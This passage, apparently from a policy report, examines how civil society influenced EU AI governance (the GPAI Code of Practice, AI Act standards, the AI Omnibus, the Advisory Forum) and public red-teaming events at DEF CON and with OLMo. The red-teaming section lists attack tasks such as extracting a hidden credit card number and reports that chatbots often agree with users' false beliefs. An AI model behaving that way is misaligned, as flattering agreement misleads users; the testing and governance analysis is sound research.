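Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to move to the weaker list. The investigators found that the two companies' lobby papers made this request in identical words. The companies may have agreed on the wording or copied it from a shared source, but they clearly did not write it independently.

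In the third draft, discrimination moved from the main list of risks to an appendix of "other types of risk for potential consideration". The main list now had four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The chairs confirmed in their notes that severity levels were now optional for everything in the appendix. A company would have to consider discrimination only if it judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

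5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a joint letter from Code participants to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, described further effects. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the company had chosen. Smaller firms building products on the model might not learn about the other risks, because the company could argue that it had no duty to share information on them.

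Google and Microsoft may have brought about the change, since their request was specific and the timing fits, but the chairs also had a legal argument for it. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and discrimination is not specific to the most advanced ones, since much simpler software for sorting job applications or welfare claims can also discriminate. The drafters also reasoned that other laws, and the companies that build finished products, were better placed to deal with discrimination.

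Opponents reasonably answered that the Act's definition also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that the drafters had read it too narrowly. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that large models magnify old risks because so many products depend on them. If hundreds of recruitment firms build on one biased model, an applicant rejected by one firm may face the same bias at the next. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that newer models still discriminate, but more covertly, which makes the bias harder for makers of finished products to detect.

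Both readings of the definition are defensible, so the chairs could have had reasons for the change other than the lobby papers. The papers probably helped, since the change closely matched what the two companies had requested, but no published document shows that the chairs made it because of that request.

The final text partly reversed the earlier change. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must list possible systemic risks for each model and "will draw upon" examples that include "non-discrimination". This wording is firmer than "potential consideration". The final text also removes the words "large-scale" and "illegal", as CDT had asked, though from a less important part of the Code. It lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risks.

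But discrimination is still not one of the four risks, such as cyberattacks, that every signatory must treat as systemic. Under the Code, a systemic risk must now be specific to advanced capabilities. A company could therefore put discrimination on its initial list, note that older models discriminate too, and conclude that it doesn't have to assess the risk further.

The partial return went part of the way toward what the joint letter and the lawmakers had asked for, which suggests that the protests had some effect. The lawmakers may have had more influence than the participants because they could say with authority what they had meant by the Act. But Parliament had no vote on the Code, so the lawmakers also had to rely on persuasion.

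### Why the companies had leverage

Companies were the only participants who could bargain by threatening not to sign the Code. For example, a company that expected to spend €5 million proving its compliance with the AI Act on its own would sign a Code that cost €4 million to follow, but not one that cost €6 million. Each new demand in the text brings some company closer to refusing. If many refuse, the Commission must check each company's separate arrangements, and it will have spent a year on a Code that the main developers ignore.

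Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign. In their joint letter, participants also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code to win signatures.

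A rights group's signature had no such value, because the Code placed no duties on rights groups. These groups could offer good arguments or publicly embarrass the Commission, but the Code could work without their consent.

Companies still had limited leverage. They could not block the Code, and refusing to sign would not free them from the AI Act. Each company could keep the Code from applying to itself by not signing, but it could not veto the text. The option to refuse still gave companies influence over the text because the drafters cared so much about getting signatures.

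The copyright requirements were also weakened. Earlier drafts would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The losing side included publishers, which have their own lawyers and lobbyists. The AI companies were far richer, but a lack of money is unlikely to fully explain the outcome.

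The Commission was also under political pressure to lighten the rules. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The Commission may have needed little persuading, since it already wanted lighter rules. Virkkunen had promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Canada's minister had similarly moved away from regulation before he consulted anyone.

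The bargaining apparently continued after participants had sent their last comments. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. If so, the companies did not get everything they wanted, since the discrimination provision became slightly stronger in those months.

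A day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft went on to sign. The concessions did not satisfy Meta, which had complained most loudly. It announced later in July that it would not sign, and the Code went ahead without it.

### Walking out or staying

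Some civil society organisations also left. Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted stronger safeguards against deepfakes and false information, withdrew before the drafting ended. Unlike Meta, it could not make the Code less useful by leaving. The drafting continued, and the departure only weakened the Commission's claim to have included everyone.

Others stayed without much enthusiasm. "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it," one anonymous representative told the investigators, but added that the minimum standards might fall even lower if nobody was there to defend them. Both worries were reasonable, because official descriptions of the Code continued to cite about 1,000 participants, including people who thought the text was bad, and anyone who left could no longer ask the chairs questions or attend late workshops.

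Article 19, CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council and other organisations behind the joint letter stayed in the process but publicly criticised the third draft. This probably made more sense than leaving quietly, because they could still submit detailed amendments and the Commission could hardly present them as satisfied. It also took more work, and many of these organisations had only one or two people following the whole process.

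Groups that stayed in the process also saw small gains outside their main demands. BEUC, for example, welcomed the third draft's new requirement that companies keep a model's documentation for ten years after withdrawing the model. Feedback could also weaken the text. The first draft required a company's safety report on a model to match what its managers actually used to make decisions. The chairs removed this requirement because some respondents warned that it would be onerous and could lead legal departments to restrict internal research on risks.

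### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to help run the process. According to the investigation's sources, these contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised some of the written comments for the drafters. Condensing thousands of pages, whether done by contractors or by machine as in Canada, can affect what decision-makers notice.

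All three had links to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French firms adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. It named Wavestone a partner of the year in 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services together with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google, Microsoft and Meta were paying corporate members of the think tank.

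Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the bid because Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman had already warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

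The public administration scholar Christoph Demmke was more cautious. He told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion, though he thought the arrangement could be a problem politically. The complaint is about a risk of bias that the Commission could have avoided, and nobody has identified a comment that the contractors suppressed or distorted.

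No ruling on the complaint appears to be public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three open inquiries about AI in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about the consultants. Her office may have rejected or closed the complaint, or may never have opened an inquiry.

### Objecting to the finished Code

One of the three inquiries concerns the Code, and it shows how hard the text is to correct. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the Code excused companies from this requirement when they lacked the data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

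Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If that is right, someone who objects to a single provision has nowhere to take the objection once the text is final, because the chairs have finished their work and the Commission will not amend it. The Commission could have rejected the whole Code over one flaw, but that was unlikely three weeks before the rules took effect.

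Anjinho opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), and asked the Commission why it thought it lacked the power to assess individual parts.

A Signatory Taskforce under the Commission now discusses how to apply the Code. At its third meeting it considered how companies should forecast their models' future capabilities and recognise harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The Code leaves much of the judgement on these points to companies, so the meetings may affect what it requires in practice. Judging by its name, the taskforce is a forum for companies that signed the Code.

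## Seats on EU standards committees and the AI Act Advisory Forum

Civil society organisations could comment on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the chairs wrote it. Some of these organisations have experts in the working groups that write the standards for another part of the AI Act.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for schools, workplaces and courts. Providers must manage the risks, use suitable data and let humans oversee the system, but the Act gives few details on how. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to be "acceptable", so someone has to define that word in terms engineers can apply.

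The EU gave standards bodies the job of writing the technical standards for the AI Act. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the law then presumes that companies following it comply. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is easiest, and most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. If the standard omits a protection, the products will therefore probably lack it too.

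The EU has relied on such standards since 1985, mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) credits the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell with observing that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Laboratory tests can show whether a teddy bear catches fire, but they can't determine how many qualified women a recruitment tool may wrongly reject before the risk becomes unacceptable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the investigators that a company could meet every requirement for detecting bias and still cause harm.

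### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts when the Commission sends a standardisation request. It sent one on AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2025 it issued an amended request to cover the high-risk rules in the final Act.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which has five working groups. Most experts join through a national standards body, usually for a membership fee. In the working groups they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. They decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important party keeps up serious opposition, even if some members disagree.

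A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a second ballot, the Formal Vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it.

The EU funds four stakeholder organisations to take part in this system. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental groups, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms. Because SBS represents businesses, only the other three are civil society organisations. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), all four may observe any technical committee and send experts to any working group, with the same rights as the other experts. They may also submit an opinion on a draft, and every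 voter can see that opinion while the ballot is open.

| Step | Who decides | What civil society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | The funded organisations give their views beforehand |
| Drafting in JTC 21 | Experts, by consensus | Propose text and object, if it has an expert in the group |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Comment; the funded organisations can also submit an opinion |
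| Formal Vote | National standards bodies | The funded organisations can comment and submit an opinion, but not vote |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | Try to persuade the Commission |
| Formal objection | Commission, after Parliament or a member state objects | Try to persuade Parliament or a government to object |

Civil society comes closest to decision power during drafting. Serious opposition prevents consensus, so a stubborn and well-prepared expert can hold up a clause. However, somebody must judge whether opposition is serious enough to count, and an organisation without an expert in the group can't oppose anything there. Even with these limits, experts in the group have more power than participants in the Code of Practice had.

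The European Commission has the power to reject a finished standard, and it has already turned down one candidate. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. One such international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI. The Commission ruled that it did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). A bank whose software wrongly refuses loans to immigrants, for example, may face little risk itself if nobody finds out.

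Rights groups had good reason to welcome this ruling, but it depended on an institution with the power to refuse, the European Commission. If Parliament or a government objects to a standard after citation, the Commission also decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Rights groups can't start that procedure.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, including on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

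The Commission gave the European Ombudsman a very different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. ETUC, which chairs the task group, described the survey as a way to collect statistics on diversity in the working groups (ETUC, 2025).

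These counts contradict each other less than they seem to. The Commission's majority combines four kinds of people, and civil society could make up 9 per cent of the committee in both counts. Even on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 people, or 45 per cent, come from outside companies and consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as "independent" in the questionnaire, this group would have had 72 people, more than half of the total.

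Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because its sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office, and because consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. But a self-employed consultant could honestly tick "independent", and some presumably work for small firms or for no particular client, so neither classification would suit all 24 consultants.

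The samples also differ. In January 2025 the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts, so the online search missed at least 57 of them. The people it found are unlikely to be typical, because consultants have services to sell and so have much more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee. The search may therefore have overstated the share of consultants. The questionnaire could have erred the other way if people who care about inclusiveness were more willing to answer questions about it.

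The online count is easier to check than the official one, because the questionnaire results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login, and the Commission passed on only the combined share, without a separate figure for civil society or the number of replies. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", while admitting that it had no official figures. A change of categories seems more likely to explain most of the difference than a shift in the committee's membership by March.

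It is unclear whether industry has a majority. Civil society is probably a small minority either way, since the Commission's figure gives no reason to think otherwise. The Commission said that societal organisations had clearly sent more experts than they do for other safety laws. This is plausible, since few people from rights groups would want to spend years on technical subjects such as toy flammability.

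Headcounts also don't show when experts from different countries work for the same company. A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each, and its employees may then sit on the committee as experts from different countries. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM on the committee. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions, which looked like consensus, but "in fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." That is a single anonymous account, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer federation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from another.

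The Commission argues in its defence that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. This is a good reason to have many company experts on the committees. It is a weaker reason to let one company's employees represent several countries, because a fourth Microsoft engineer probably adds more to the company's influence than to the committee's knowledge.

### What the seats cost and what they bring

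The Commission reported the average yearly grants it gives the four organisations for standards work:

| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |

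The total is about €4.2 million a year and covers every field in which the EU uses standards, not only AI. The largest grant goes to the organisation for small businesses. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of what the four organisations spend on taking part, but that they still struggle with the length of the processes and the cost of participating.

Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit, though they are not among the four funded organisations. The Commission has offered separate grants for experts from societal organisations, universities and small firms. Hallensleben still thought that large corporations typically had more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

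Serving as an expert on JTC 21 is a lot of work. In March 2025 the committee issued a health and safety paper with tips for managing the stress of heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A rights group with one expert has to choose which drafts to work on, whereas a company with four can divide the drafts among them.

Civil society experts have helped draft important standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* credits ETUC with contributing to those on risk management and quality management. SBS leads the working group responsible for both standards, as well as the one on how companies demonstrate compliance. This gives SBS some control over how the group works, but SBS must still find consensus.

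Preparation matters a great deal in such groups. Shrishak explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company can submit its existing internal policy and shape the draft from the start. Civil society groups can also prepare material in advance. In October 2025, the consumer group ANEC presented a fundamental rights checklist for judging whether AI standards protect consumers, at an event supported by the European AI & Society Fund.

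It is too early to tell how much these contributions changed. The Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act when it answered the Ombudsman in February 2026. The working group for the quality management draft unanimously agreed to it on 14 October 2025, so no civil society expert in the group objected strongly enough to delay it. They may have been satisfied, or decided that this draft wasn't worth contesting.

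### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make public the experts' employers and the committee's minutes and working documents, have consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* contains her opening letter to the Commission's president.

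The code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless the people concerned agree. Working documents must stay inside the cooperating bodies. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's platform see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them, so the Commission was overseeing the preparation of texts with legal force without a record of the drafters' employers.

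Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice made this harder to defend. In *James Elliott* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to finished standards. Anjinho noted in a letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

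The Commission replied that the second ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. That is a reasonable argument for withholding draft texts, but a weak one for withholding a list of employers, which the members do not sell. The Commission had also mentioned data protection in its earlier answer to Corporate Europe Observatory. This is a better reason to withhold names, but the committee could publish how many of its experts each company employs without naming them.

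Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would keep out the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. This is probably right, but it answers only part of the request, because a company's engineer could disclose who pays them and still stay on the committee.

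On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. The Commission had good evidence that its reviews were meaningful. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

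The finding means that the Commission did its job adequately under the current rules. Anjinho did not find that the committee was balanced or open enough. Her office announced the decision two days later under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The Commission is free to decline them. Even if it agrees, it would still have to get two private organisations to change their practice, and it told Anjinho that their rules of procedure were an internal matter.

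### Cutting a vote to save time

In mid-October 2025, while the inquiry was under way, the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC adopted what it called exceptional measures, removing one of the points at which somebody could stop a draft. The standards were badly late, and companies would need time to adapt to them before the high-risk rules applied, which was due to happen from August 2026. The November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the measures.

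The board allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the national bodies had voted for it at the public enquiry. Suppose the national bodies approve a draft on testing that requires companies to include disabled people among the test users, but the working group then drops the requirement while dealing with comments. In a Formal Vote, ANEC could attach an opinion and urge the national bodies to reject the weaker text. Without one, the text goes straight to publication, and only the Commission can still keep it from gaining legal effect.

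The board also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the full working groups for information and final comments. For those six standards, experts outside the small groups would comment on the text instead of writing it, much like participants in the Code of Practice. An organisation whose only expert divides her time between several standards is less likely to be represented in a small group.

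Small groups do write faster, and the delay also harmed the public, because late standards gave the EU a reason to postpone the protections themselves. Two weeks earlier, the board had tried a milder measure, pausing new AI projects that the Commission had not requested until the requested ones had completed their enquiries. When some experts objected to the October package, the committee's chair responded with a plan for carrying it out that, according to the newsletter, took their concerns into account.

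The argument for urgency weakened within months. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed to a postponement in May 2026. This gave standards that had looked almost too late in October 2025 more than a year of extra time, which might have been enough to hold the missing votes.

### How the AI Omnibus was prepared

The postponement was the main change in the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The Commission calls a package an "omnibus" when it changes several rules at once to simplify them. Its call for evidence on a wider package covering data, cybersecurity and AI closed on 14 October 2025. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus 36 days later, on 19 November.

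The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the changes were targeted and technical, so there were no real alternatives to compare. This is true of only some of the proposal. The Commission could have postponed the high-risk rules for six months, for two years, or only for companies whose standards were missing, and these options differ in how many people they would have left unprotected and for how long.

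Six days after the proposal, Anjinho published a finding on three other cases in which the Commission had cited urgency to skip the usual impact assessment and public consultation. The cases concerned laws on companies' duties to check their supply chains for abuses, on migrant smuggling, and on farming subsidies. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) restates that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

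Anjinho's main objection was that the Commission's rules allowed exceptions for urgency without defining it, so its leaders could call anything urgent. In the supply chain case, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, so outsiders can hardly expect generous deadlines.

Her finding did not cover the AI Omnibus, and the Commission gave a different justification there, so it would be wrong to cite it as a ruling against that proposal. But it does show that skipping these steps had become something of a habit. In response, the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions, to seek at least some targeted input on urgent proposals, and to publish the supporting evidence within three months of making a proposal. But in April 2026 it listed "political context" among the grounds for urgency, which could cover almost any proposal.

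The three-month limit may not help much either. Negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the Commission proposed it. If another law moved that fast, the public might not see the evidence until the negotiations were more than half over. When Anjinho closed the three cases in June, she wrote that the Commission had not yet been clear enough about what it would do.

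Critics of the AI Omnibus still won some changes. The best example is that the final agreement kept a registration requirement the Commission had proposed to drop. Under the AI Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a high-risk field, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A firm might argue this about recruitment software that only puts CVs into a common format. The company must still write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

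This is a substantial win, because a rights group can't challenge a company's decision to exempt itself if it has no way to learn of the decision. Rights groups' objections to the Commission's plan may well have helped, but the EU's data protection authorities had also objected, and Parliament and the member states had votes on the law. The agreement at least shows that the proposal could still be improved once it reached institutions that could change it without the Commission's permission.

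### The Advisory Forum arrives late

The AI Act created an Advisory Forum that could have advised on all this. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it is the only formal body in which the Act gives civil society a role in guiding how authorities apply it. ECNL, a non-profit that works on the legal rights of civil society, has a member on the Forum.

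The call for Advisory Forum members closed in September 2025. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, and the forum first met on 19 June, six weeks after the deal on the AI Omnibus. ECNL pointed out that the forum had also missed work on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk systems. In April, ECNL had brought together more than 35 organisations and researchers to urge the Commission's AI Office to hurry. The Commission received more than 700 applications, which explains part of the delay, but it took less time to propose the AI Omnibus and see it through to an agreement than to choose the forum's members.

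The forum's legal powers are modest. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, it "may prepare opinions, recommendations and written contributions at the request of" the Commission or the member states' AI Board. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board was stronger in one respect, because the city had to ask for its review before the council voted, while the Commission can make most decisions under the AI Act without consulting the forum.

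The Act makes two exceptions, both concerning standards. The Commission must consult the forum, among others, when it prepares a standardisation request and when it drafts "common specifications", the technical rules it can write itself if harmonised standards are not delivered or prove inadequate. The forum had no members when the Commission issued its amended request in 2025, so only the second requirement is still useful for the current round of standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but it was willing to reconsider if the finished standards were poor.

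### Who sits on the forum

The Commission selected 174 members, of whom 36 (21 per cent) represent organisations registered as non-profits. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

This warning is fair, but the measure behind it is rough. Many business associations are legally non-profits, so the number of public interest groups could be lower than 36. But the Act treats academics as a separate group, and many have no commercial stake, so the other 138 members are not all on the side of business. Judging whether the forum meets the Act's test would require sorting every member by interest rather than legal form. Consultants posed the same difficulty in the count of JTC 21.

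The forum also has five permanent members: the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. If the forum discusses whether a standard is too weak, the organisations that produced it will be there to defend it. They can answer technical questions, which is useful, but no rights group has a permanent seat.

A body this large can't do much in full session. In a six-hour meeting, 174 members would have about two minutes each, even if no one from the Commission spoke. Most of the work will probably happen in subgroups, so it matters who joins them and who writes their reports.

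As of 7 July 2026, more than two weeks after its first meeting, the forum had not yet settled its rules of procedure or chosen its two co-chairs, according to ECNL. The European Commission says the members elect the co-chairs and vote on the rules. The forum's early business was therefore mostly organising itself, and its first annual report should show what advice the Commission asked for afterwards.

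ECNL has sent the Commission recommendations for the rules on behalf of a group of rights organisations and researchers. Voting is an obvious concern, because if opinions need a simple majority of the 174 members, the 36 non-profits would need 52 allies even if they all agreed. A right to attach a dissenting opinion might help them more. The Commission can ignore the majority's advice anyway, and a well-argued dissent would at least give Parliament and the member states a written objection they could take up.

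## Public red-teaming events

Participants in a public red-teaming event produce evidence by recording how the model misbehaved, whereas members of an EU standards committee argue over wording. A transcript in which a chatbot invents a law is harder for an organiser to dismiss than an opinion. The model's owner can still choose not to act on it, and whether anything changes depends largely on what the owner agreed to before the event.

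### The companies' conditions at DEF CON

The first big public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group of machine learning and security specialists who meet at the convention, organised it with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

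In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that they had decided to cancel the event by the end of January 2023. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a wave of articles about chatbots' failures, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff expected a contest in breaking chatbots to produce more of them. A trial with students in March and support from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy brought the companies back. In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to keep the models anonymous and to wait until six months after the event to disclose findings.

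The waiting period came from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The maker has a reason to hurry because the published flaw will carry its name. At DEF CON the companies got the waiting period, but because the models were anonymous, the published flaws would not name them. The companies could ask for these terms because the event was worth little without their participation. Companies that threatened not to sign the EU's Code of Practice had leverage because the code, too, was worth little without them.

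### Fifty minutes for 21 tasks

Participants did not choose what to test. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, was in charge of designing the tasks, and she and AI Village discussed them with the companies and other partners. The organisers linked each task to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. Their data summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, lists all 21 tasks, such as making the model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, describe a law that doesn't exist, or state a stereotype as fact.

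Each contestant had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which is less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. Few did, and the 2,244 participants averaged about eight conversations each. They exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, or 73 per participant. That count includes the models' replies, so the average participant wrote fewer than 40.

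People could choose tasks from the list, and they tended to pick puzzles. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while the task on false information about citizens' rights, which could deprive someone of a vote or a fair trial, drew 275. This is unsurprising at a hacker convention with a scoreboard, but it means that the amount of testing each task received reflected how fun it was to try more than how badly a failure could hurt people.

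The evidence rules narrowed the tasks further. For false statements about the law, the economy or citizens' rights, participants had to be able to verify the correct information on Wikipedia. This made grading quicker and fairer, but it also excluded the knowledge that outsiders are best placed to bring. A tenant who knew that a chatbot had misstated her town's eviction rules could not have earned points for reporting the error unless Wikipedia covered those rules.

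Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had made the chatbot fail. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42 per cent. (The organisers give 45.39 per cent, which would be right if they had left out about 430 submissions, perhaps because nobody had graded them.) Both figures measure how often graders agreed with participants, not how often chatbots fail. About 15 per cent of all conversations ended in an accepted submission, but this isn't a plain failure rate either, because it depends on which tasks participants chose and how good they were at them.

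Grading also required knowledge that the organisers did not always have. At a trial at Howard University that July, one organiser could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that no single person could grade such a contest properly.

### What became of the 2023 findings

Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The public got a transparency report in April 2024, nearly eight months after the event.

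Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, two of the companies under test, and all the partners, including the companies, saw it before publication. The executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), describes the analysis as independent. Advance review is normal when a report might reveal something dangerous, and nobody has shown that a company removed anything. But participants had no such chance to check how the report described their work.

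The most useful finding was that successful attempts often looked like ordinary conversation. People tell chatbots what they believe and prefer, and a chatbot may then agree with them when they are wrong, so users can end up with false information without trying to trick the chatbot. Another finding was that the models generally matched the hostility of what users wrote and did not push them to greater extremes.

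The analysis did not identify which company's model had failed at what, because the data carried no company labels. Comparing the companies would have been unreliable anyway, since some had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra filters. But without labels, a reader can't ask any particular company what it did about a finding. None of the eight companies appears to have published a fix that it attributed to the event. They may well have made some, since they could use the conversations to improve their models, but an outsider would have no way to tell.

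### Complaints about one model, in 2024

The next year's organisers replaced the contest with something closer to a complaints procedure. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, which its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had volunteered. To win money, they had to show that OLMo fell short of the claims in its "model card", a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. A single failure was not enough, because language models give varying answers and any of them will sometimes be wrong.

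According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), an account by the organisers and judges, 495 participants filed 200 reports over two days. The judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation that worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo. They assessed whether each reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card, and they paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Volunteers helped participants argue their case.

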